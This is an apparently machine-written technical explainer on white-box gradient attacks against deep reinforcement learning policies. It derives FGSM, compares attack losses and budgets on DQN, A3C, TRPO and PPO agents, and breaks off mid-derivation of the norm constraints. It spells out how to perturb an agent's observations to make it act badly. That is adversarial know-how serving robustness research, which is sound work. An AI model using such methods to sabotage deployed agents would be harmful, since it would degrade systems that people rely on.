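# White-box gradient attacks on the inputs of deep reinforcement learning policies

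## Deep reinforcement learning policies and the attack in outline

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network, called the policy, reads a description of the current situation, such as the last few frames of a video game or the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints, and its output determines the next action. A white-box gradient attack adds a small change to that description, intended to make the policy act badly. The attacker knows the network's architecture and weights (hence "white-box") and can therefore calculate how changing each input number would change the output. A per-step attack changes the input at every time step. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers and began applying it to game-playing agents in early 2017.

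### The agent's loop

Much of this research uses the setting from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013), in which an agent plays games on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. At each time step, the agent picks one of the legal actions, which numbered between 4 and 18 in the paper's games. The emulator updates its internal state and the game score, then sends the agent an image of the screen and a reward equal to the change in score. An observation is what the agent reads at one time step.

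The agent receives an observation, never the emulator's internal state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, uses separate symbols for the true state and the observation. The distinction matters here because the attacker changes the observation but not the true state.

The rewards of one episode, from the first step to the end of the game, add up to the return:

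G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ a little below 1. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the damage from attacks using the undiscounted sum, averaged over ten episodes. "Return" here means the undiscounted sum. An agent's natural return is its return without an attack, and its attack return is its return under attack.

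Mnih and colleagues trained their Atari agents on clipped rewards, +1 for any gain and −1 for any loss, but evaluated them on the game's actual score. The score that an attack lowers is therefore close to the quantity the agent learned to maximise, though the two differ in games where rewards vary in size.

### What the four algorithms put out

The training algorithms that matter for these attacks are DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO. They differ much more in how they train the network than in what the trained network does.

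DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues' 2013 paper, outputs a Q-value for each legal action, which is the estimated return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. A single pass through the network gives all the Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the largest. Suppose the Q-values in a frame of Pong are 1.31 for "up", 1.30 for "stay" and 1.12 for "down". The agent moves up, but a shift of just over 0.01 in the gap between the first two values would make it stay put. During training the agent sometimes takes a random action instead, with a probability also written ε, which is unrelated to the ε of the attacks.

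*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Many copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared set of weights. The network has two outputs, a softmax that gives a probability for each action and a single number that estimates the value of the current state. The second output, called the critic, is used to guide training. At test time the agent samples its action from the probabilities.

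*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which also trains a policy that gives a distribution over actions. TRPO limits each update so that the new policy's action distributions differ from the old policy's by only a small average amount, as measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced this constraint with a simpler mechanism. PPO computes the ratio of the new to the old probability of each action taken. Once that ratio has moved outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no additional improvement in the objective. PPO appeared in July 2017, after the first attacks on policies, so the earliest experiments don't include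 it.

TRPO and PPO limit how much a policy's output can change when the weights change and the observation stays the same. An attacker changes the observation of a policy whose weights are fixed, so these cautious updates do not guarantee that the policy will be steadier under attack.

When actions are continuous, like the torques in a robot's joints, a network can't have a separate output for each action. For its robot experiments, "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" uses a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units that outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over the torques, from which the agent samples. Plain DQN can't handle continuous actions, so attacks on DQN agents target agents that choose from a small set of discrete actions.

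### Two kinds of observation

A raw Atari frame is a colour image of 210×160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, then shrank and cropped it to 84×84. They stacked the last four processed frames into one input, called the frame stack, which has 84×84×4, or 28,224, numbers. Huang and colleagues kept this format and scaled the brightness values to run from 0 to 1, so perturbation sizes are measured on that scale.

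The frames are stacked because a single frame does not show motion. A still image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, while several frames give the network an approximate velocity (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The agent acts only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats the chosen action in between. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a common version of the pipeline, in which each of the four images is the pixel-by-pixel maximum of two successive frames. The stack spans 16 game frames, or about a quarter of a second at the console's 60 frames a second.

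The other kind of observation is a short vector. MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies, which researchers use to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. In the TRPO experiments, the observation consisted of the body's positions and velocities: 10 numbers for the swimmer, 12 for the hopper and 18 for the walker. Because the vector already includes velocity, the policy doesn't need a stack. The numbers don't share a common range, as pixels do with 0 to 1, and there is no picture, so a change can't be judged by whether a person would notice it.

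### The fast gradient sign method, from a linear function

The standard attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, and its derivation takes a few lines. Start with a function that weights its inputs and adds them up:

g(x) = wᵀx = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The attacker may add a perturbation η to x, provided that no coordinate moves by more than ε. This ε is the perturbation budget. The output becomes

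g(x + η) = wᵀx + wᵀη

and only the second term is the attacker's to choose. It is a sum of separate products wᵢηᵢ. Each product is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. Hence

η = ε·sign(w)  and  wᵀη = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

No perturbation within the budget does better, since no single product can exceed ε|wᵢ|. To push the output down, the attacker reverses every sign.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that its effect grows with the number of inputs, n. If the weights have average size m, the output moves by εmn, though no input moves by more than ε. For a frame stack of 28,224 numbers, with weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.001 (a thousandth of the range from black to white), the output shifts by about 0.28. If a coin toss decides whether each coordinate moves up or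 down by 0.001, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically shifts by about 0.0017, some 170 times less. With the same weights and budget, an attack on the walker's 18 numbers could shift the output by at most 0.00018. The weights of a small MuJoCo policy need not be the same size as those of an Atari policy, but the comparison suggests that an attack on a short vector needs a larger budget per coordinate.

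A policy network is not linear, so the method replaces it with its tangent. Let J be the attack loss, a function of the observation that grows as the policy's output moves away from the action it would have chosen. Near x,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + ηᵀ∇ₓJ(x)

The gradient ∇ₓJ now stands where w stood, and the best perturbation for the approximation is

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x))

The attacker computes this gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but with respect to the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed. This requires only one forward and one backward pass, little enough computation to repeat at every step of a game.

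The shortcut worked well on image classifiers from the start. With pixels between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a simple softmax classifier to mislabel 99.9% of a standard set of handwritten digits, and a deeper network to mislabel 89.4%. Changes from such a large budget were plainly visible, though a person could still read the digits. For policies, *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared FGSM directly with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the Pong agent, while FGSM succeeded at budgets far below that. The noise only brightened pixels, so it differs slightly from the coin toss above, but that difference can't explain so wide a gap.

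It is less settled why following the tangent works so well. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space and bend at the borders between regions, so *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation by counting the borders along a line. The FGSM direction crossed more borders than a random direction did, and the original and perturbed inputs lay in different regions. The paper takes this to falsify the linear explanation. The result does seem to rule out exact linearity, but a function can bend slightly at many borders and still rise steadily, which is all the attack needs. The derivation is therefore more reliable as a method for constructing attacks than as an explanation of why networks are vulnerable to them.

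### The per-step attack

The attack takes place inside the agent's loop. At time t, the game is in true state s_t, and the attacker has a copy of the policy network.

1. The environment produces the true observation x_t, a frame stack or a state vector.
2. The attacker runs the network on x_t and computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to x_t.
3. The attacker forms η_t = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x_t)) and hands the policy x_t + η_t in place of x_t.
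4. The policy computes its output from the perturbed observation, and the agent takes an action a_t.
5. The environment moves from the true state s_t to s_{t+1} under a_t and pays the reward r_t.
6. The loop starts again from s_{t+1}, until the episode ends. The sum of the rewards is the attack return.

The attack doesn't alter the game itself. In Pong, the ball's position, the rules and the scoring stay the same, and the emulator has no record of the perturbation. The perturbation does harm only by changing the agent's action. If a DQN agent's largest Q-value belongs to the same action before and after the perturbation, the attack has no effect at that step, however much the other Q-values change. With an A3C, TRPO or PPO agent, the perturbation changes the probability of each action, and the agent may still sample a good one. When the action does change, the game responds to it under its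 usual rules. Huang and colleagues show a case in Pong where the DQN agent would have moved its paddle correctly on the true frames, but on the perturbed ones it misses the ball and loses the point.

In the usual set-up, each processed frame stays in the stack for four consecutive decisions. The loop above computes a new perturbation for the whole stack at each decision, so the policy can receive four different versions of the same frame. In effect, the attacker can alter frames the policy has already seen. This is a generous assumption, and whether anyone outside a laboratory could do this is a separate question.

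### Early 2017

Two groups extended FGSM from classifiers to trained policies at about the same time. OpenAI dates the paper by Huang and colleagues to 8 February 2017. It covers DQN, A3C and TRPO agents on four Atari games, and all the agents lost a large part of their return under small perturbations. Kos and Song attacked an A3C agent on Pong, using a coarser resolution of 42×42 pixels and perturbing every frame. They describe the paper by Huang and colleagues as concurrent and independent, and both groups had submitted to the same workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations.

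Behzadan and Munir's *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* appeared slightly earlier, in January 2017, which complicates the question of who was first. They trained a DQN on a home-made version of Pong and drew 100 pairs of consecutive observations from its memory. They then perturbed these observations to make the network prefer some other action, using FGSM and a second method that picks out the most influential pixels. The second method succeeded every time, while FGSM succeeded less often as training went on. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected a second network with different weights.

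Behzadan and Munir, however, wanted to corrupt an agent while it was still learning, and their attacker did not know the agent's weights and had to work from a replica. Huang and colleagues cite their paper and claim to be the first to attack an agent at test time. The claim looks fair on that definition. Behzadan and Munir had already shown that FGSM can change a Q-network's preferred action on a stored observation. In February, Huang and colleagues went further: they let a trained policy play whole episodes under attack and measured the return it still earned.

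## What the attack optimises when actions are discrete

To attack an image classifier on a picture of a 7, the attacker computes the classifier's error on the label "7" and changes the picture along the gradient that increases the error. A frame of Pong has no label for the correct action, and the reward that follows from an action may arrive many steps later, through a game engine that the attacker can't differentiate. The attacker therefore uses a function of the network's output at the current step that tends to go with a lower return. Several such attack losses are in use for agents with discrete actions, and they can push the same observation in different directions.

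### Away from the agent's own choice

Huang and colleagues used the agent's preferred action as the label. They assumed that the trained policy plays well, so that the action with the most weight is the right one. Write x for the true observation, x′ for the perturbed one, a* for the top action at x, and πᵢ(x′) for the probability of action i at x′. Their loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution with all its weight on a*. Only one term of the cross-entropy is left:

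J_top(x′) = −log π_a*(x′)

The attacker maximises it, which means making the top action as improbable as the budget allows.

A policy network usually computes one score zᵢ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating the loss then gives

∇J_top = Σ πᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_a*), summed over all actions i other than a*

Each bracket is the direction in which one alternative gains relative to the top action. The probabilities weight these directions, so alternatives the agent is more likely to choose have more influence on the perturbation.

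This attack is untargeted, since any change of action counts as success. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with targeted attacks, which raise the probability of one particular action and can let an attacker steer the agent into chosen states.

Because the label is the agent's own choice, it is sometimes a bad action, and pushing the agent off it may then help the agent. This is probably rare enough not to matter much for a strong Atari agent, but it means that a high value of J_top does not prove that the attack did harm.

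### Why a greedy DQN gives no gradient

A3C, TRPO and PPO agents output probabilities, so the formula applies to them directly. A DQN agent's greedy choice is equivalent to assigning probability 1 to the top action and 0 to the rest. J_top is therefore −log 1 = 0 while a* remains the top action, and jumps to infinity once another action overtakes it. Because the loss is flat everywhere except at the jump, its gradient is zero for almost every observation, and FGSM cannot use it to choose a perturbation.

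Changing the measure of distance doesn't help. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a greedy DQN, this distance is 0 if the top action is unchanged and 1 otherwise.

The Q-values do change gradually with the observation, and the greedy choice discards that information. Huang and colleagues recovered it by passing the Q-values through a softmax:

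πᵢ = exp(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/T)

The number T is the temperature, which they set to 1. The softmax exists only in the attacker's calculation, and the agent goes on choosing greedily. Fischer and colleagues do the same when they treat Q-values as the scores that enter a softmax. The gradient becomes

∇J_top = (1/T) Σ πᵢ (∇Qᵢ − ∇Q_a*), again over all i other than a*

and this is almost never zero. It does have a price, which is that the attacker now optimises the behaviour of an imaginary agent that samples its actions, while the real one switches only when one Q-value passes another.

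### Toward the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that lowering the probability of the best action doesn't necessarily raise the probability of a bad one. A classifier has no "worst" wrong label, they pointed out, but an agent does have a worst action. They defined it as the action with the lowest Q-value in the current state, and they defined an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take it. With a_w for the worst action, their loss is

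J_worst(x′) = −log π_aw(x′)

which the attacker minimises. The downhill direction is

−∇J_worst = Σ πᵢ (∇z_aw − ∇zᵢ), summed over all actions i

so the perturbation lifts the score of the worst action relative to every other action at once. For a DQN the scores are again Q-values divided by the temperature.

Pattanaik and colleagues stated a theorem that minimising this loss gives the "optimal" attack on a reinforcement learning agent. In the proof, the target distribution puts all its weight on a_w, so the cross-entropy reduces to −log π_aw. Because the logarithm is increasing, the observation that minimises the loss also maximises π_aw, as their definition of an attack requires. The proof doesn't involve the return.

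### A worked example

A made-up agent with two input numbers and three actions shows how much the choice of loss matters. At the true observation the Q-values are

Q = (2.0, 1.9, 1.0) for actions a, b and c

and their gradients with respect to the two inputs are (0, 0), (1, 2) and (3, −4). Assume that the Q-values are linear nearby, so that the gradients stay the same. Taking b instead of a costs the agent 0.1 in expected return, and taking c costs 1.0.

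With T = 1 the softmax gives probabilities of 0.440, 0.398 and 0.162. The gradient of the top-action loss is

0.398·(1, 2) + 0.162·(3, −4) = (0.88, 0.15)

Both components are positive, so FGSM adds ε to both inputs. The Q-value of b rises by 3ε to 1.9 + 3ε, that of c falls to 1.0 − ε, and that of a stays at 2.0. The agent switches to b once 3ε exceeds 0.1, at ε of about 0.033. A full step in this direction never makes the agent choose c, however large ε is.

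For the worst-action loss, the downhill direction is

(3, −4) − (0.88, 0.15) = (2.12, −4.15)

FGSM now adds ε to the first input and subtracts it from the second. The Q-value of c rises to 1.0 + 7ε, and that of b falls to 1.9 − ε. The agent switches from a to c once 7ε exceeds 1.0, at ε ≈ 0.143.

| Budget ε | Top-action loss: action taken (cost) | Worst-action loss: action taken (cost) |
|---|---|---|
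| 0.02 | a (0) | a (0) |
| 0.05 | b (0.1) | a (0) |
| 0.10 | b (0.1) | a (0) |
| 0.20 | b (0.1) | c (1.0) |

Neither loss is better at every budget. Between 0.033 and 0.143, an attack with the worst-action loss uses the whole budget to push the agent towards an action it can't make the agent choose, so it does no damage. Above 0.143, an attack with the top-action loss does only a tenth of the possible damage.

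The comparison changes if the agent samples its actions, as an A3C agent does. Suppose the same three numbers are both the policy's scores and the true values of the actions. Without an attack, the agent's average Q-value per choice is 1.798. At a budget of 0.05, the top-action attack achieves its objective by moving probability from a to b, but it also makes c less likely, so the average rises slightly to 1.810. The worst-action attack at the same budget lowers the average to 1.745, although it wouldn't change a greedy agent's action. Pattanaik and colleagues' objection is therefore strong for stochastic policies, where any added probability on a bad action lowers the average, but much weaker for a greedy DQN under a small budget.

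A simple calculation gives an attacker the better column of the table at every budget. In the linear approximation, action i overtakes the top action when ε exceeds

εᵢ = (Q_a* − Qᵢ) / ‖∇Qᵢ − ∇Q_a*‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components. The formula gives 0.1/3 for b and 1.0/7 for c. An attacker could compute it for every action, at most 18 on the Atari, and aim at the lowest Q-value within reach. (With several alternatives close together, the chosen action must also overtake the others, so the attacker would have to check the result.)

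### What the temperature does

The factor 1/T in front of the gradient has no effect on FGSM, which keeps only the signs. The temperature still affects the attack because it changes the weights πᵢ inside the sum. In the example, the second component of the top-action gradient is proportional to 2π_b − 4π_c, which is positive only when b is more than twice as likely as c. This happens at temperatures below about 1.3.

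At T = 2 the probabilities are closer together, the second component turns negative, and the top-action loss produces the same step as the worst-action loss. With a budget of 0.05 the attack then fails, even though 0.033 would have been enough at T = 1. The step increases the loss as intended, lowering the softmax probability of a from 0.391 to 0.377, which is below the 0.382 that the successful step would have given, but the agent still takes the same action.

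Scaling the Q-values has the same effect as changing the temperature, because only the ratio Q/T enters the softmax. Halving every Q-value in the example leaves the agent's choices the same in every state, but the attacker at T = 1 now gets the perturbation that the original Q-values gave at T = 2. T = 1 is therefore an arbitrary setting, whose effect differs between an agent trained on rewards of ±1 and one trained on raw game scores in the thousands.

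When T is large compared with the gaps between Q-values, the weights are almost equal, and the attack lowers the top action's Q-value relative to the average of all the others. This can easily happen in Atari games, where one wrong move is often harmless and the Q-values lie close together. The Pong frame invented earlier, with Q-values of 1.31, 1.30 and 1.12, has softmax probabilities of 35.5%, 35.1% and 29.4% at T = 1. The action that trails by 0.19 has nearly as much influence as the one that trails by 0.01, although only the second could easily overtake the top action.

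When T is small compared with the gaps, nearly all the weight falls on the closest competitor. The gradient's direction then suits an attack on a greedy agent, but its magnitude becomes tiny. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect FGSM. In the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning, a gap of about 17 at T = 1 makes the top probability round to exactly 1, and the term for the top action can drop out of the gradient. At a gap of roughly 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, and the greedy DQN's original problem returns. Agents trained on clipped rewards should seldom have gaps this large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the settings of Fischer and colleagues, a true Q-value can't exceed 100 in magnitude, and gaps between actions are normally far smaller.

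### The margin

The softmax is avoidable. A greedy agent changes its action exactly when some other Q-value passes that of a*, so the attacker can maximise the difference directly:

M(x′) = max Qᵢ(x′) − Q_a*(x′), with the maximum over all i other than a*

M is negative while the agent keeps its original action and positive once it has switched. If j is currently the best alternative, the gradient of M is ∇Qⱼ − ∇Q_a*. M has no temperature parameter, and multiplying all Q-values by a positive constant doesn't change the signs of its gradient. In the example, j is b, the gradient is (1, 2), and the attack succeeds at perturbation sizes above 0.033 regardless of how the Q-values are scaled.

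Zhang and colleagues use this margin in a defence. For each state in a training batch, they find the perturbation within the budget that maximises M, then adjust the weights to reduce that maximum. This loss term has a floor of −c, where c is a small positive constant, so it stops falling once the top action leads by more than c under the worst perturbation found. They note that cross-entropy would also work, provided the aim is to keep the top action unchanged.

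The margin picks the alternative with the smallest gap in Q-value, which isn't always the one that needs the smallest perturbation. An action that trails by 0.2 may be easier to reach than one that trails by 0.1 if its Q-value is much more sensitive to the input. The margin also shares the main limitation of the top-action loss, which is that it doesn't account for how bad the new action is. If anything, it favours mild mistakes, since the closest competitor is by definition the one with the smallest drop in Q-value. For an agent with a clear second-best action in most frames, an attack could change nearly every decision and still do modest damage per step.

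### Divergence between distributions

A fourth loss has neither a target nor a label. The attacker makes the whole action distribution at x′ differ as much as possible from the one at x, usually as measured by the KL divergence:

D(x′) = Σ πᵢ(x) log( πᵢ(x) / πᵢ(x′) )

Zhang and colleagues introduced an attack of this type for continuous actions, called maximal action difference (MAD). Later papers disagree on whether it extends to discrete actions. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MAD as inapplicable to discrete action spaces and uses another gradient attack as its baseline on Pong, whereas Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, report results for MAD on Pong. The disagreement seems to be about Zhang and colleagues' final formula, which compares the means of two Gaussians and so doesn't apply to discrete actions. The divergence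 they started from is defined for any policy that gives every action some probability. A greedy DQN puts all its probability on one action, so it again needs the softmax.

For a softmax policy the gradient is

∇D = Σ ( πᵢ(x′) − πᵢ(x) ) ∇zᵢ(x′), summed over all actions i

At the true observation x, the two sets of probabilities are equal, so every term of the gradient is zero and a single FGSM step leaves x unchanged. The gradient is zero because x is at the minimum of a curved loss, whereas the greedy DQN's loss is flat. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem with their PPO defence and avoided it by adding random noise to repeated gradient steps. An attacker can likewise start from a random point near x and take several steps.

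The starting point of gradient ascent can determine whether the attack does harm. In the example, with a budget of 0.05, the divergence has two local maxima in opposite corners. One is the worst-action step, which raises the first input and lowers the second, and has a divergence of 0.0105. At the other, the divergence is 0.0090, the probability of c drops from 16% to 12%, and a sampling agent's average Q-value rises from 1.80 to 1.84. Gradient ascent that starts on the wrong side will reach this second maximum and improve the agent's play.

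The obvious objection to a divergence loss is that it measures how much the policy changes, not whether the change is harmful. However, it doesn't require Q-values or the assumption that the top action is correct. Most large changes to a well-trained policy are also probably harmful, since such a policy is hard to improve by accident.

*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) proposes DAPGD, an attack that maximises another measure of difference, the Bhattacharyya distance, which is based on the overlap of two distributions. The paper also tries the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the 2-Wasserstein distance. It argues that maximising the Bhattacharyya distance shifts the distribution more broadly, including the neighbours of the most likely actions. On the Goal, Circle and Button tasks, DAPGD's average reduction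 in reward was 18.67% higher than that of the best competing attack. Continuous actions have natural neighbours, but joystick actions such as "fire" and "left" have no such order, so it's doubtful how much of the advantage would carry over.

### Cart-pole and mountain car

Pattanaik and colleagues tested the worst-action loss on two small control problems. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays balanced. In mountain car, it drives an underpowered car out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it gets out. The agents were double DQNs, a variant of DQN designed to reduce its tendency to overestimate Q-values. Like DQN, they keep a second copy of the Q-network that changes more slowly, called the target network.

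The attack differs from Huang and colleagues' in more than the loss. At every time step it does the following:

1. It passes the target network's Q-values through a softmax, computes the gradient of J_worst at the true observation, and scales the gradient to length 1.
2. It draws a step length at random and moves that far in the downhill direction.
3. It finds the action that the agent would take at the resulting observation.
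4. It looks up the target network's Q-value for that action at the true observation.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several times and hands the agent the perturbed observation whose action had the lowest Q-value.

Steps 3 to 5 check the result. FGSM takes one full-sized step and uses the result without checking it. Pattanaik and colleagues' attack tries several step lengths and keeps the most damaging, which protects it against steps that overshoot or lead to a harmless action.

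They compared the sampled gradient attack with three others. A "naive sampling" attack adds random noise several times and applies the same check, without using a gradient. A stochastic gradient descent version takes as many gradient steps as the main attack has samples and uses the final point without a check. The third was their version of Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack. They scaled the state variables to between 0 and 1 and plotted the return, relative to the return without an attack, against the size of the perturbation. The sampled gradient attack reduced the return most on both problems, followed by naive sampling. Gradient descent and FGSM reduced it less.

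The ranking points to the check, although Pattanaik and colleagues presented this result as support for their loss. The standard version of cart-pole has only two actions, left and right, so making the best action less likely is the same as making the worst action more likely. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, which both attacks discard. The loss therefore can't explain any difference between the attacks' results on cart-pole. The attacks still differ in the check, the sampled step lengths and how each one measures the size of its step.

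The gradient descent variant is further evidence, because it uses the worst-action loss without the check and did worse than random noise combined with the check. Mountain car has three actions, so the loss could have contributed something there. Measuring how much would require running the top-action loss with the same sampling and check, a combination that isn't among the four.

Random search does so well partly because the states are small, with two numbers in mountain car and four in cart-pole. In the worked example, which also has two inputs, a random perturbation within a budget of 0.1 switches the agent to b a quarter of the time, so ten tries have a 94% chance of finding one that does. The worst-action gradient step fails to find one at the same budget. On a frame stack, where random noise hardly changes the output, random search would be close to useless.

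Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that used a radial basis function network, which builds its Q-values from a grid of smooth bumps. These agents lost less of their return than the double DQNs. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that deep networks give "jerky", piecewise linear Q-values, so a small change of state can make the agent choose a bad action. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

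### How far "optimal" goes

The theorem assumes that the Q-values are nearly correct, as Pattanaik and colleagues acknowledge. They justify this by noting that the values converge in tabular Q-learning as training continues, but add that nobody has proved the same for deep networks. A trained agent takes its lowest-valued action almost only by accident, during exploration, so the network has had little training data on what follows from it. The attack therefore picks its target using an estimate that is likely to be among the least reliable. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a long line of work on learned Q-values that are consistently too high. An equal overestimate for all actions would not change their ranking, but an uneven one can change which action is ranked worst.

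For a DQN agent, such errors affect only the choice of target. The Q-network is the policy, so its gradient correctly predicts which action the agent will take even if its value estimates are wrong. A3C, TRPO and PPO agents pose a more basic problem because their critics estimate the value of a state and don't rank the actions in it, although Pattanaik and colleagues list A3C among the algorithms to which their definition applies. An attacker who wants the worst action has to train a separate Q-function or use the policy's least probable action instead. The second option is unreliable because, once two actions are both clearly inferior to the best one, training does little to make a disastrous action less probable than a merely poor one. Critic-based losses for continuous actions have a related problem.

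Against a greedy agent, the worst-action loss also works only if the budget is large enough to make the worst action the agent's top choice. In the worked example, this takes more than four times the budget needed for the easiest switch. The check in the published attack reduces the problem by rejecting useless perturbations and keeping one that causes a lesser mistake if the search happens to find it. However, it can't find a lesser mistake that lies in another direction. In the example, all the samples lie on a single line, and b is never the top action along it.

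Even with accurate Q-values and a generous budget, forcing the action with the lowest Q-value may not harm the agent most. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent is left undisturbed after the current action, but a per-step attack continues to disturb it. An action that seems to do little harm may lead to a state where the next perturbation does severe damage, while the action with the lowest Q-value may lead to a state that is easy to defend. Zhang and colleagues define a separate action value in which the attacker stays active at every later step, and an optimal attacker would minimise that value. Estimating it requires knowledge of how the game responds to actions, which a single gradient of the policy doesn't contain.

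Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, turn this into a formal test. They call an attack formulation optimal only if every solution to its objective lowers the agent's expected return, from every state, to the minimum the budget permits. They sort the existing per-step methods into four types and prove that each can fail the test in some environment. In their example, an agent walks past a trap. A "myopic" attacker keeps it from taking the best action at each step, while a stronger attacker leads it into the trap. So "optimal" in Pattanaik and colleagues' theorem means optimal for a single decision, according to the agent's own estimates.

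In many experiments on Atari games, the choice of loss makes no visible difference because the simplest loss already reduces the score almost to its minimum. Fischer and colleagues attacked DQN agents with the top-action loss and a softmax over Q-values, using four gradient steps and a budget of 0.004 per pixel. The average score fell from 20.20 to −20.73 on Pong, where the minimum is −21, and from 33 to 0 on Freeway, a road-crossing game. The differences between losses should show up mainly at smaller budgets or against agents that are harder to attack.

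### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In one such harder case, Wang and colleagues attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment and chooses actions from an internal memory built up over many frames. An isolated perturbation influences such an agent less than one that reads only the last four frames. The perturbation budget was large, at 24 of 255 brightness levels.

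Their own attack uses yet another loss, the output of the agent's critic. DreamerV3's critic gives probabilities qₖ for a series of value ranges, or bins, ordered from low to high. The attacker minimises the average bin number:

v(x′) = Σ k·qₖ(x′)

so that the agent expects a poor future. Zhang and colleagues had objected to losses of this kind years before. A critic applied to x′ estimates how good the perturbed observation looks, and the attacker wants to know how bad the resulting action is in the true state. The two needn't agree. An agent that wrongly believes it is losing may still play the right move.

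The loss nevertheless did best on Pong, where DreamerV3 scores 21 without an attack:

| Attack on Pong | Score under attack | KL divergence of the action distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' critic-based attack | 3 | 0.184 |
| MAD (KL divergence) | 7 | 0.155 |
| Illusory | 16 | 0.138 |
| PA-AD (Sun and colleagues) | 17 | 0.069 |
| UAP-RL | 18 | 0.098 |
| DAPGD (Bhattacharyya distance) | 19 | 0.080 |

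"Illusory" is an attack designed to be hard to detect, and UAP-RL adds the same pattern to every frame. Each score is an average over only five episodes, so small differences in the table mean little.

The plain KL loss comes second, well ahead of newer methods, and larger changes in the action distribution generally go with lower scores. On this evidence, ignoring whether an action is good or bad doesn't weaken the divergence loss much in Pong. The relation doesn't hold on a simulated walker with continuous actions, where PA-AD changed the action distribution the most but reduced the reward by 17%, compared with 26% for the critic-based attack. Wang and colleagues also show the failure from the T = 2 calculation in a real agent. At one moment in Pong, the Illusory attack clearly changes the agent's scores for its actions but not the action it chooses.

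The critic loss accounts for only part of the lead. Wang and colleagues also restrict the perturbation to 32 directions computed in advance and smooth it from frame to frame. When they kept the critic loss on the walker but dropped both techniques, the reduction in reward fell from 26% to 13%. Another test in the same series comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They kept both techniques but replaced the critic's value with the agent's prediction of its immediate reward, and the reduction fell to 5%. The loss that reflects the long-run consequences of the agent's behaviour thus reduced reward about five times as much as the one that reflects the next reward, though only on one task with one type of agent.

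*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests attacks on DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO policies in Atari games, which are the most relevant agents here. It too compares complete methods, which differ in perturbation size and in whether they use gradients or train a network to generate the perturbations. It reports that the FGSM-based attack leaves conspicuous noise in the frames, and that reducing the noise to hide it weakens the attack. None of these papers isolates the effect of the loss for these agents by varying only the loss and holding the agent, perturbation budget and number of gradient steps fixed.

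## Perturbation norms and budgets on Atari frames

So far ε has been the largest change allowed to any one number in the observation. An attacker could instead limit the overall length of the perturbation, or the total amount of change, and let a few pixels change a lot. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, writes all such limits as ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p selects the norm, the measure of size. For a perturbation η with d components, the norms in common use are

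‖η‖∞ = the largest |ηᵢ|

‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + … + η_d²)

‖η‖₁ = |η₁| + … + |η_d|

Huang and colleagues ran FGSM under each of them.

### The best single step under each norm

In the linear approximation, a perturbation η raises the attack loss by ηᵀg, where g is the gradient at the true observation.

Under ℓ∞, the best step is the familiar η = ε·sign(g).

Under ℓ2, the attacker has a fixed length to use, and a vector of fixed length raises the loss most when it points along the gradient. Huang and colleagues set the length to ε√d, which gives

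η = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂

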